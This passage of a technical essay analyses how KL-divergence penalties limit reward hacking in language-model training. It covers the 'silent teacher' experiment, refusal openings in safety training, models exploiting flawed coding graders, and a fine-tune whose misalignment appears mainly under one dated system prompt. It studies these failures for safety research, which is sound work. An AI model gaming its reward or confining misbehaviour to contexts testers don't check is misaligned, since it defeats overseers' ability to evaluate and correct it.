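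The protection is also limited because the theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1, where an ordinary success and a switched one earn the same. If the switch earns slightly more, the ordinary solution is no longer optimal, and without a penalty the objective has no term that keeps the policy near it. The theorem also assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, which isn't true of a neural network. In a small experiment with images of digits, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence preserved more prior knowledge than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that real training only approximates the nearest solution.

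### Sentences and plans

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks how much of language models' apparent good sense comes from limits on how far training moves them. It starts with a thought experiment about a device that makes any described outcome happen. Its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes, throwing her body clear. The post observes that such solutions seemed common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and uncommon in language models.

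The post suggests a reason from the history of training algorithms. Successive methods came to judge actions against a baseline and to limit how much each update changed the probabilities of actions. A policy trained this way should rarely blow up the building, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have already worked for it. The post acknowledges that this makes such behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out, and that people really want a small change in outcomes rather than in actions.

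This point about discovery is sound, but limiting each update doesn't limit the total change. If each update can raise the odds of a switch by at most 20 percent, 51 updates can raise them from one in 10,000 to about even. Only a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model resists the total change.

One commenter on the post doubts that even this penalty does much to constrain plans. The commenter thinks it works mostly from sentence to sentence, preventing gibberish but not reward hacking, so the model may still write fluent paragraphs "whose natural conclusion is that egregious reward hacking is the way to go". Golechha and colleagues found a case of this general kind, in which models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit flawed coding tests.

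The reply is right about the practical effect but, taken literally, wrong about the mathematics. The divergence covers the whole text, so it includes the improbability of the plan, but the policy incurs that part of the penalty only where it commits to the plan. Suppose the reference model would decide to tamper with a test once in 1,000 attempts. Making that decision every time adds 6.9 nats. If the next 2,000 tokens carry it out in the way the reference model expects, they add almost nothing. The decision to tamper therefore works as a context switch, even though no sentence in it looks strange.

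The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward's errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policies then reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens. However, this result assumes that utility has no upper limit, so it offers little reassurance about a score between 0 and 1 in which a modest error recurs at every step.

The opposite worry, that staying close to human behavior rules out too much, came up in a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues. One commenter argued that where past rewards are a good guide to future ones, past normal behavior probably is too. Another replied that reward generalizes further than behavior, since people might reward a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if some of the steps are things they would never do. Under the formula for π\*, a brilliant solution and a harmful trick are equally likely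 if they have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model, so a designer can't set β to admit the solution and exclude the trick.

### Resetting the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, which shrank the updates. Replacing the reference with a recent snapshot and resetting the optimizer's state let the policy keep improving.

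Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive what this does to the optimum. If each round of training reaches its own optimum, every round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β). After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

where reference means the original model. This is the optimum for a single run with the coefficient β/k. With enough resets, the penalty toward the original model becomes negligible.

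In the worked example with 20-step episodes and β at 0.1, the best policy enters the odd mode in 0.07 percent of episodes after the first round, and in 0.5, 3.4, 20 and 64 percent after the next four. The fifth round's reference model already enters the odd mode in a fifth of its episodes, so forcing the switch adds only about 1.6 nats, compared with 9.2 at the start. A developer who tracked only the divergence from the current reference would see modest numbers throughout. To detect the change, they would have to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it.

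Resets worked better in practice than this calculation might suggest. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts using a learned reward, and judged the summaries with a separate, stronger reward model. With a one-billion-parameter model, the summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference policy. They also compared a run with resets and a β of 0.3 against a run without resets and a β of 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The learned reward was similar at that point, but the quality score was significantly higher with resets. They attribute this to the path training takes, arguing that long rounds settle in regions where small changes to the policy barely alter the reward and where the learned reward is more accurate.

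So two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce policies of different quality. The formula for π\* describes the pressure on a policy but doesn't predict where a particular run will end. But these summaries were at most about 100 tokens long, and each earned a single score. An agent that collects reward over thousands of steps has far more to gain from a switch, and each reset also lowers the KL penalty it incurs for switching.

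## The experiment with a teacher that learned to stay silent

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested their argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, under a limit on its total KL divergence from a reference model. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student also stayed silent.

Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, was both the student and the teacher's reference model. The researchers used the base version, trained only to predict text. They described it as nearly state of the art, but it is now several generations old.

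### How the teacher earns reward

Each episode is a transcript that begins with a fixed opening and ends at 256 tokens. The agent writes when the latest speaker label is the teacher's, and Mixtral writes when it is the student's. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, scores the reply from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as reward. An empty reply gets a neutral score of 0.5. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

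Because the scores add up and the transcript has a fixed length, short exchanges have an advantage. To use invented numbers, suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, while a silent one takes ten tokens, all of them labels and line breaks, and scores 0.5. In 200 tokens the teacher can fit five ordinary exchanges, for a total of 4.5, or 20 silent ones, for a total of 10. If single spacing saves two tokens per silent exchange, 25 of them fit, and the total rises to 12.5.

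So the main flaw in this reward is that it adds up the scores of the replies. DistilBERT scores an empty reply as neutral, which is arguably right. If the reward had been the average score per reply, a mildly friendly conversation would have scored higher than silence.

The student is also unusually predictable. Mixtral generates its replies at a temperature of 0.05, which raises every token's probability to the 20th power and rescales the results. If one token is 1.5 times as likely as its only rival, the student picks it 99.97 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. Once silence becomes even slightly more likely than any other reply, the student is almost always silent. When Mixtral serves as the teacher's reference model, its temperature is 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

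### A budget inside the policy

Cohen and colleagues turned to a budget because no fixed KL coefficient they tried both restrained the agent and let it learn. The controller that Lambert describes brings runs with different random seeds to the same divergence, so researchers can compare them. But it takes about 116 updates to raise the coefficient tenfold, whereas a limit built into the policy applies within every episode.

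Their agent is a small addition to Mixtral. It takes the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers, together with the fraction of the episode remaining, and passes them through a single trained layer. This layer produces an adjustment for each of the 32,000 possible tokens, and adding the adjustments to Mixtral's own scores gives a new distribution, a. One further output determines what fraction of the remaining budget the agent may use on the next token. The program then mixes the two distributions,

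policy = α · a + (1 − α) · reference

and searches for the α between 0 and 1 at which the policy's divergence equals this allowance. If even a has a smaller divergence than the allowance, α is 1.

Suppose 4 nats remain, the allowance is half of that (2 nats), and a puts almost all its probability on a token to which Mixtral gives a probability of 0.001. An α of about 0.39 produces a divergence of 2 nats. If the agent then samples the token, the program deducts the actual log-ratio, about 6 nats. If it samples something else, the log-ratio is about −0.5, so the budget rises to about 4.5 nats. Averaged over both outcomes, the deduction is 2 nats.

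Under the accounting described in the paper's appendix, the expected divergence over an episode can exceed the stated budget, though by no more than the largest log-ratio of a single token. If the agent samples the unlikely token, it exceeds its budget by 2 nats and has to copy Mixtral from then on, but if it doesn't, it can try again with a larger budget. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats are therefore best treated as approximate.

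Training used proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. It ran for 6 million steps, and the budget rose steadily from zero to its final value over the first 3 million. At 256 tokens per episode, training included at least 23,000 episodes. That is far too few to find a 20-nat opening by chance, but the agent could learn the pattern in stages because each empty exchange earns reward by itself.

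### What the agents learned

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher uses enough of it early in the episode to establish mutual silence, then stays silent with little further divergence. It also switches from double to single spacing, and almost all the divergence from that change also comes at once. A budget of 10 nats is too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that the replies are empty. The teacher still uses almost the whole budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

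Cohen and colleagues report that the first few responses account for a large fraction of the total divergence that goes into empty responses. Some of this comes from the agent's design. At the start of training, the extra output sets the allowance for each token at 1/16 of the remaining budget. An agent that kept this setting and always used its full allowance would on average use 64 percent of its budget in its first 16 tokens and 87 percent in its first 32. Training can change the setting, but early divergence alone is still weak evidence of a context switch.

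The continued silence is much better evidence. An agent that has used up its budget can only do what Mixtral would do in the same context, so if the teacher stays silent at that point, Mixtral itself must be predicting silence. A fixed coefficient would not allow this check.

The student's silence also helps keep the divergence low, because it becomes part of the context in which Mixtral predicts the teacher but doesn't itself count toward the divergence. Since the same model plays both parts, an opening that makes a silent teacher more likely under Mixtral probably makes a silent student more likely too. A human student would be more likely to ask what was wrong, which might cause the reference model to return to predicting ordinary conversation. The agent would then have to diverge again to restore the silence.

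### Longer episodes

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same, and trained for another 3 million steps. The share of empty responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats. It should have fallen if the average divergence per token determined how strange a conversation looked, because doubling the length had halved that average.

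We would expect this after a context switch, because the ordinary responses at the start make up a smaller share of a longer conversation. For example, if the first three responses contain words and the next 20 are empty, 87 percent are empty. Adding 25 more empty responses raises this to 94 percent. The agent with a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens is also silent more often than the one with 10 nats over 256 tokens, even though both budgets average about 0.04 nats per token.

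The agents on longer episodes also trained for 9 million steps instead of 6 million, and the paper doesn't describe a control group that received the extra training at the original episode length. Better optimization could therefore explain some of the rise at 20 nats. This matters less for the main point, because extra training doesn't explain how the agents could stay silent for about twice as long without a larger KL budget.

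### How a judge model rated the transcripts

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is also old now, compared pairs of transcripts and picked the one with the better teacher behavior. It also picked the one with the more complex or unpredictable behavior. The table shows how often each side won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
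| 20 nats v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% v. 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% v. 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% v. 85.7% (±4.0) |

The judge's age is a minor problem, because it doesn't take a strong model to recognize that a silent teacher is worse than one who talks. The confidence intervals are more misleading. Their widths imply about 300 comparisons in each case, so they cover variation between transcripts but not between training runs, and there were only three runs at each budget.

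The researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because its agent earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable for a claim about well-optimized agents, but a developer would also want to know how often training finds the silent strategy. One failure in four runs suggests that training doesn't always find it at 10 nats.

### One conversation in 22,000

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent is further from human behavior than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggests. If a policy always does something that real teachers do in fewer than one in 22,026 conversations, its divergence from them is more than 10 nats. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations "collected for training purposes" would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So they guess that the agent's divergence from the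 source of the data is above 10 nats, while its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10.

The guess about teachers is plausible, but the calculation assumes that the agent produces the silent pattern nearly every time, and the agent with 10 nats had only moderate success. If it produced the pattern in half of its episodes, the divergence would exceed 10 nats only if real teachers did so in fewer than one in about 1.9 billion conversations. At 90 percent, the figure would be about one in 96,000. A weaker pattern, such as a few empty responses, might appear in almost all of the agent's episodes, but it would also be more common among people. The agent with 20 nats is silent more reliably, but its threshold is one in 485 million, which is hard to judge by intuition.

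Mixtral learned to predict documents, and some documents with speaker labels may be blank worksheets or transcripts that lost their text when someone copied them from a web page. After several empty turns, a document like this is a sensible explanation for the text so far. The agent might then behave much like the source of Mixtral's training data but very unlike any teacher. Nobody has counted how often such documents occur.

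In either case, the penalty fails for a designer who wants the agent to behave like a good teacher, but for different reasons. In the researchers' account, Mixtral gives too much probability to something its data source wouldn't do. In the other account, it correctly predicts a broken document, and the mistake is using documents as a stand-in for a trusted person.

### What the experiment tests

The experiment doesn't test Theorem 1's premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, since silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. The other premises are that an imitator can't rule out some behavior its demonstrator would never show, that an optimizer can exploit this, and that the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior in novel situations.

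Cohen and colleagues consider this part of the argument confirmed in practice, but the experiment only partly supports that. It shows that an optimizer can make behavior that is rare under the reference model common within a small KL budget. It doesn't establish that the demonstrator would never behave this way, which depends on the guess about one conversation in 22,000.

The evidence about simplicity is weaker still. The researchers didn't compare silence with a more complex behavior that started out equally rare under Mixtral and earned the same reward. The agent's design also favors simple behavior, because a single layer can learn to raise the probability of a line break at the start of the teacher's turn but probably can't learn to steer a conversation over many turns. A more capable agent might have learned to flatter the student, or to persuade it to write cheerful one-word answers.

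The experiment also doesn't include an unprecedented event of the kind the theorem relies on. The teacher has to use part of its budget to create the unusual context itself. The experiment is closer to the repetition loops that language models readily continue, since a silent conversation repeats the same two labels. It shows that the teacher can learn a context switch of this kind and that the switch can increase its reward, but it isn't evidence that an agent would behave normally for a long time and then switch when something new happened.

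A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In both cases, an optimizer maximizes a flawed score while staying close to something normal. Closeness is measured here by KL divergence instead of distance from the original image. The comparison fits the optimization, but an adversarial image normally still looks ordinary to a person, while anyone who read these transcripts would notice the silence at once.

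### No known replication

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the code is public and the seven runs took about 25 days on two A100 graphics processors. Interest in the question may have declined as developers dropped the penalty from some of their training, a change that Ackermann and colleagues note. In the version they published at a conference in 2025, Cohen and colleagues repeat the caveat that systems are too weak, but much stronger models are now available for a new test.

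The closest later work, *Don't Peek at the Answer*, is theoretical. It argues that when reward depends only on whether a model's final answers agree with one another, a per-token KL penalty favors changing the few answer tokens over changing the whole chain of reasoning. This supports the general idea that a policy can reduce its penalty by concentrating its changes in a few tokens, but it does not cover the silent teacher's further advantage of making them early.

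A replication could use the token substitution from *Sparse but Critical*. Mixtral would generate the text, and the trained teacher would take over only at tokens where Mixtral's KL divergence from it exceeds a threshold. The combined text's total divergence from the teacher would then be at most the threshold times the length, or 2.6 nats for a threshold of 0.01 and 256 tokens. Researchers could see how many of the teacher's tokens it takes to produce a silent conversation, and whether they all come at the beginning. Replacing the student with a different model, at an ordinary temperature, would show how much the silence depends on Mixtral talking to itself.

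## What other trained language models show

The silent teacher is a single experiment, so it would help to find context switches in models that other people trained for other reasons. A context switch requires that most of the trained model's divergence from the reference model fall in a short stretch of text, and that the reference model continue the new behavior by itself once that stretch is in its context. Neither condition is enough alone, because a trained model may always begin with a stock phrase that has no effect on the rest of its answer, and the later text may have been likely under the reference model even without the short stretch.

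### Refusals

The clearest case, a benign one, comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, base models without safety training, and the models usually complied. The researchers then supplied the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the response harmful.

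| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The safety-trained versions of these models gave harmful responses 0 and 2.1 percent of the time with no words supplied. The base models did about as well when given the longest opening, although nobody had trained them to refuse. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then do what they declined to do, and a model can learn this from ordinary text.

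The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a safety-trained Gemma began 96.7 percent of its responses with "I am unable".

Measured in nats, the effect is large relative to the divergence that remains, but small overall. If every instruction had the average rate in the table, a policy that never gave a harmful response would need a divergence of at least 1.2 nats from the Llama base model. After "I apologize, but I cannot", it would need only 0.02 nats for the rest of the response.

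However, the opening also adds to the divergence, and Qi and colleagues don't report how often the base models begin with these words unprompted. If they do so one time in 100, always doing it adds 4.6 nats, which is more than the 1.2 nats that harmlessness alone requires. Refusing is therefore probably not the smallest change from the base model that would make it harmless. Refusing makes more sense if the reward also favors a clear refusal, since a base model's harmless responses probably include many that ramble or miss the point.

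### Where the divergence falls in a refusal

Qi and colleagues also measured KL(safety-trained ‖ base) at each token position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, and they suggest that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on those first few tokens.

But this curve doesn't measure the KL penalty for a refusal. The chain rule adds up divergences along texts that the policy generates. These measurements instead use harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the safety-trained models would almost never write such answers. The measurements show that once an answer has begun to comply, the safety-trained model predicts much the same continuation as the base model. The two models might still differ at many points during a refusal.

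The experiment with supplied openings partly fills this gap, but a harmless continuation can be quite different from the one the safety-trained model would write. One of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals is 325 tokens long. If the base model tended to stop after a sentence or preferred other wording, the divergence might average 0.05 nats per token, which would add another 16 nats over that response. So there is good evidence that the base model follows a refusal opening, but only suggestive evidence that most of the divergence comes early.

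Even if it comes early, a KL penalty isn't necessarily the cause. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses don't naturally write ones that begin by complying and then refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores responses the model generates. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training has few chances to correct what the model would do after a compliant opening.

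*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a further reason, based on gradients. It shows that when a base model already continues a response consistently, the gradient at late positions is small, so an update mainly changes the early tokens. For example, the standard imitation loss raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later word 0.98, the loss raises the first word's score about 50 times as much as each later word's.

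This argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty. The base model's tendency to continue a refusal can therefore produce the early concentration by itself.

An unlikely opening can also leave the rest of a response almost unchanged. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested what happens when models have to begin their solutions with less likely tokens. Across several models and datasets, the most likely first token was about a thousand to ten million times as probable as the 20th most likely, but using the 20th changed the share of correct solutions by at most a few percentage points. A policy that always began with the 20th token would add at least 7 to 16 nats of divergence and gain almost no accuracy.

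The choice of first token mattered more for the base version of Gemma4-31B. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 70.0 percent with the most likely first token to 55.3 percent with the 20th. The instruction-tuned version puts nearly all its probability on one first token, but its accuracy barely depends on which token comes first. The two versions probably diverge a lot early in the response, in a way that explains little about how well the tuned model solves the problems.

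### Safety training that changes more than the opening

Other training data can move the divergence to later tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the response often began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behavior. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model along harmful answers became much higher at later positions. In a test of general response quality, its win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

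In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters to recognize harmful requests. On safety prompts, the trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general prompts it stayed low. The average divergence at each position includes only responses that were at least that long, so later averages describe longer responses, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

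The reward probably explains more of it. The model had to assess the risk explicitly in its reasoning, keep both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, make the two agree, and offer useful advice. A base model would not write all of this after just a few words of refusal, so the policy had to keep departing from the base model.

The KL penalty also gave the policy little reason to keep divergence low. Sun and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for the largest model and 0.001 for the others. Their training objective averages the penalty over tokens, so at the lower coefficient a divergence of one nat at every token would reduce the objective by only 0.001. Their result shows that early concentration is not inevitable, but it provides little evidence about what a policy would do under a penalty large enough to matter.

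In a third method, the trained models diverge most from the original models partway through the response. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instructed models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then reply. They trained the models with reinforcement learning and compared them with the same models before training, under the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded during the reply.

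The untrained model already followed the decision. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be REFUSE, the model gave a safe reply every time. Training still made the model much safer when they applied the gradient only to the tokens before the reply. When they removed the decision line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test.

This is stronger evidence of a context switch than the refusal openings, because the same study found both a temporary divergence and a reference model that continued the new behavior. But the switch was mild. With the instructions alone, the untrained Llama model already gave safe replies 66.3 percent of the time, averaged over five sets of harmful conversations. If it produced REFUSE about that often, making REFUSE certain would add only about 0.4 nats. The designers had also built the format so that one decision would control the reply. The decision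 did not account for the whole effect, since training also changed the replies that followed a given decision.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. Both the trained and untrained versions diverged sharply at the first token from the original model *without* the special instructions and remained different throughout, so a KL penalty toward that model would probably not have faded after the decision.

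### Reasoning training changes scattered tokens

Training on mathematics also leaves most of a model's predictions unchanged, but *Sparse but Critical* found the changes scattered through each response. Accuracy rose gradually as the researchers inserted more of the changed tokens into the original model's text.

For the version with the larger gains, the researchers had to insert about 280 tokens per response, or roughly one token in 13, to raise accuracy on the competition problems from about 8 percent to more than 44 percent. The other version needed about 38. Inserting about 173 of the original model's tokens into the stronger model's responses brought accuracy back down to about 8 percent.

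The original model follows each insertion for a while, since it writes the text up to the next strong disagreement. Small differences in wording can affect where that text leads. Most of the original model's substituted choices looked reasonable, and often interchangeable with the trained model's, but they still led the reasoning off course.

Many small changes can add up to a large divergence. Suppose the original model gave each inserted token a probability of 0.2 and the trained model always chose it. The 38 tokens would then add about 61 nats, and the 280 tokens about 450. The silent teacher's budgets were 10 and 20 nats. If these assumptions are roughly right, a budget large enough for ordinary training on mathematics would be more than enough for a context switch, so a budget small enough to prevent the switch would also prevent most of the training.

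Sparse changes don't require a KL penalty either, since the stronger version was trained without one and its changes were still sparse. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model produced many more large differences, spread over the whole response. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own samples tends to keep it closer to the original model.

A comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B hints that tighter limits during training can shift changes toward the start of a response. The versions differed in how far each training update could raise a token's probability. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, but the average divergence at the start of responses was higher. Two settings of one model are weak evidence, however, and a limit on each update differs from a KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

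### A departure at the end

In the coding experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a KL penalty kept the models' reasoning close to the reference model's, but the final output still changed in a way that earned reward. The policy therefore didn't use its reasoning to create a new context first. The researchers caution that the flaws in these tests were easy to exploit and that the same few exploits worked on every problem, so results might differ on harder tasks.

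### Language drift

Reasoning models sometimes develop odd vocabulary and grammar that people struggle to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how this drift arises in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, but their results are weak evidence about KL penalties. A context switch might explain the drift, if a few strange words make similar language likely from then on.

The paper's formal analysis has no KL penalty. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the objective does not depend on the language of the reasoning. The paper proves that a model can then drift without limit while its expected reward never falls, because it can put almost all its probability on reasoning that people would hardly ever write, as long as the answers stay correct. Since strange language never reduces the reward, the objective creates no incentive to arrange that language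 around an opening.

Their measure of drift, KL(human language ‖ model), also runs in the opposite direction from a KL penalty. It is large when the model stops writing things that people write.

For example, if people answer a question correctly 10 percent of the time, a policy that always answers correctly but otherwise writes as they do has infinite drift, although its KL divergence from human language is only 2.3 nats.

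By another of their theorems, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The proof relies on the best policy having infinite drift, since it gives wrong answers a probability of zero. Because of this difference, the same reasoning doesn't carry over to a KL budget. In the example, a budget of 2.3 nats already allows the maximum reward, so a larger budget gains nothing.

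Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. They used legibility as a stand-in for drift and didn't measure either KL divergence directly. To test legibility, they gave other models part of a reasoning trace and asked them to guess the final answer. Traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from supervised training for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

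Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of continuing with a new question. Llama and Gemma had to learn more new behavior, which supports the paper's hypothesis that drift accompanies learning on unfamiliar tasks. But the experiments don't show where in a trace the drift began or whether the original model would have continued it. A simple follow-up would be to give the original model the first few lines of a drifted trace and see whether it continues in the same style.

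### Measurements that are missing

None of these studies reports, in nats, both the KL penalty from the tokens that switch the context and the penalty from the tokens that follow. For refusals, researchers could easily measure both, because the models' weights are public. They could generate refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat, score them under both it and Llama-2-7B, and compare the log-ratios over the opening words with those over the rest. They could then replace the opening to test how much of the models' later agreement depends on it.

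It is also unclear how much a KL penalty contributes to early concentration. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same reward with different KL coefficients and comparing where the divergence falls. If policies use context switches to reduce their penalty, a larger coefficient should shift more of the divergence into the opening while the later behavior stays the same. Golechha and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty, but on a task where the model could earn the reward by changing only its final output.

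Evidence is hardest to obtain for behavior that nobody wants. Refusals are short and common in human writing, so it isn't surprising that a base model can continue one. A reference model that reliably continues an apology for a few hundred tokens might still return to normal during a 50,000-token agent episode, and the policy would then incur the KL penalty for the switch again.

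## Penalties and reference models meant to close the gap

### A smaller budget

The simplest defense against a context switch is a KL budget far below the KL needed to switch in every episode, because a policy that can't switch in every episode can still switch in some. If the reference model switches once in 10,000 episodes, a budget of 1 nat per episode lets the policy switch in about 16 percent of episodes. Keeping that share under 1 percent requires a budget of about 0.036 nats for the whole episode. Judging by the rough estimates for *Sparse but Critical*, a budget this small would prevent nearly all useful training.

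A large KL coefficient leads to a similar tradeoff. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. A response got full reward if it defined its own test function and that function ran without an error. After training without a KL penalty, the model exploited this flaw in 42 to 55 percent of its responses, depending on the system prompt. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, it never did, but its accuracy also stayed within 3 points of its accuracy before this training under every prompt.

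The evidence that the penalty reduced learning is weaker than the evidence about hacking, which is clear. Averaged over four system prompts, accuracy was 39.5 percent before training, 44.0 percent after training without the penalty and 40.3 percent after training with it. The standard deviations between runs were as large as 6 points, so the 4.5-point gain without the penalty is hard to measure precisely.

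Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the problems under a system prompt that described an expert programmer, but applied the same penalty to responses it gave without a system prompt. Hacking fell to 0.2 percent or less, and average accuracy was 44.2 percent. They suggest that the penalty made the exploit rarer in every context, leaving fewer chances to find and reinforce it during training.

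This method doesn't directly penalize a context switch. If a policy copies the reference model when there is no system prompt and hacks when there is one, its penalty is zero. Supervised training can produce a policy much like this. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, always with a system message giving the date as July 4, 2031. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.8 percent of the time with that message and 40.3 percent with other prompts. When they added a similar penalty under the default prompt to confine the behavior to one context, the rates were 59.5 and 2.1 percent. A developer who tested that second model only under ordinary prompts would see little misalignment.

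### Other measures of divergence

Another option is to keep the reference model and replace KL divergence. Suppose a policy makes certain an event that has probability 0.0001 under the reference model. The KL divergence is 9.21 nats. The total variation distance is 0.9999. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(x)² / reference(x) − 1

and for this event it is 9,999.

Total variation is the worst of the three for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximizes reward under a cap on total variation, it raises an action's probability above the reference model's only if that action is optimal for the reward. If the policy had raised the probability of a worse action, it could earn more reward by moving a little of that probability to a sequence of optimal actions. This wouldn't increase total variation, which doesn't depend on how unlikely the new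 actions were, so the original policy wouldn't have been the best one under the cap.

This holds even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. The penalty is therefore least useful when the designers fear optimal behavior.

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows much faster than KL divergence for unlikely events, but it doesn't remove the advantage of switching context. For a policy that always produces the same actions, χ² is e^KL − 1. In the worked example with actions a and b, 500 steps of b have a KL divergence of 14.2 nats if the reference model has an odd mode and 2,303 nats if it doesn't. The corresponding χ² values are about 1.5 million and 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Both measures rank the two cases in the same order, and a cap of 22,025 on χ² excludes the same fixed sequences of actions as a cap of 10 nats on KL.

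The two measures differ more when a policy does something unlikely in only some of its episodes. Raising an event's probability from q to p gives

χ² = (p − q)² / [ q(1 − q) ]

A KL budget of 1 nat and a χ² budget of 1.72 restrict fixed sequences of actions equally. But a policy can make a one-in-10,000 switch in 16 percent of episodes under the KL budget, and in only 1.3 percent under the χ² budget. The χ² budget also blocks the rare extremes that Kwa and colleagues described. Raising an outcome's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds less than 0.0002 nats to the KL but 100 to the χ².

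The difference between a KL penalty and a χ² penalty is even larger when the penalty is multiplied by a coefficient β. Suppose β is 0.05, a behavior with probability 0.0001 earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy under a KL penalty produces the behavior almost every time, while the best policy under a χ² penalty produces it about 0.11 percent of the time. The χ² penalty would therefore stop most context switches, but it would also stop a policy from learning a correct solution that the reference model finds once in 10,000 attempts.

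### Penalizing time spent in unusual states

A penalty on actions compares what two policies do in each state, but it doesn't measure how often they reach that state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing the difference between the policies' occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, usually with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

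In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin, so the policy learns to make each dose slightly smaller than the reference policy would. Over time, these small differences move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the reference policy.

The same idea applies to a context switch. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.01 percent of its time in an odd context and the trained policy spends 99 percent there. The KL divergence between these shares is about 9.1 nats, however long the episode lasts. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract the penalty from the average reward per step, so a longer episode doesn't reduce it. In an earlier example, each b added 0.01 of reward, β was 0.1, and switching became worthwhile after about 102 steps. With an occupancy penalty and the same β, switching would never be worthwhile,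 because the policy would gain 0.01 per step and lose about 0.9.

Nobody can read these shares directly off a neural network, so the researchers train a second network to tell states the policy visits from states the reference policy visits. Its output estimates the log-ratio of the two shares. The training program reduces the reward at every step by an amount that grows with this estimate.

They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the measured reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Then

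true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ measured gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

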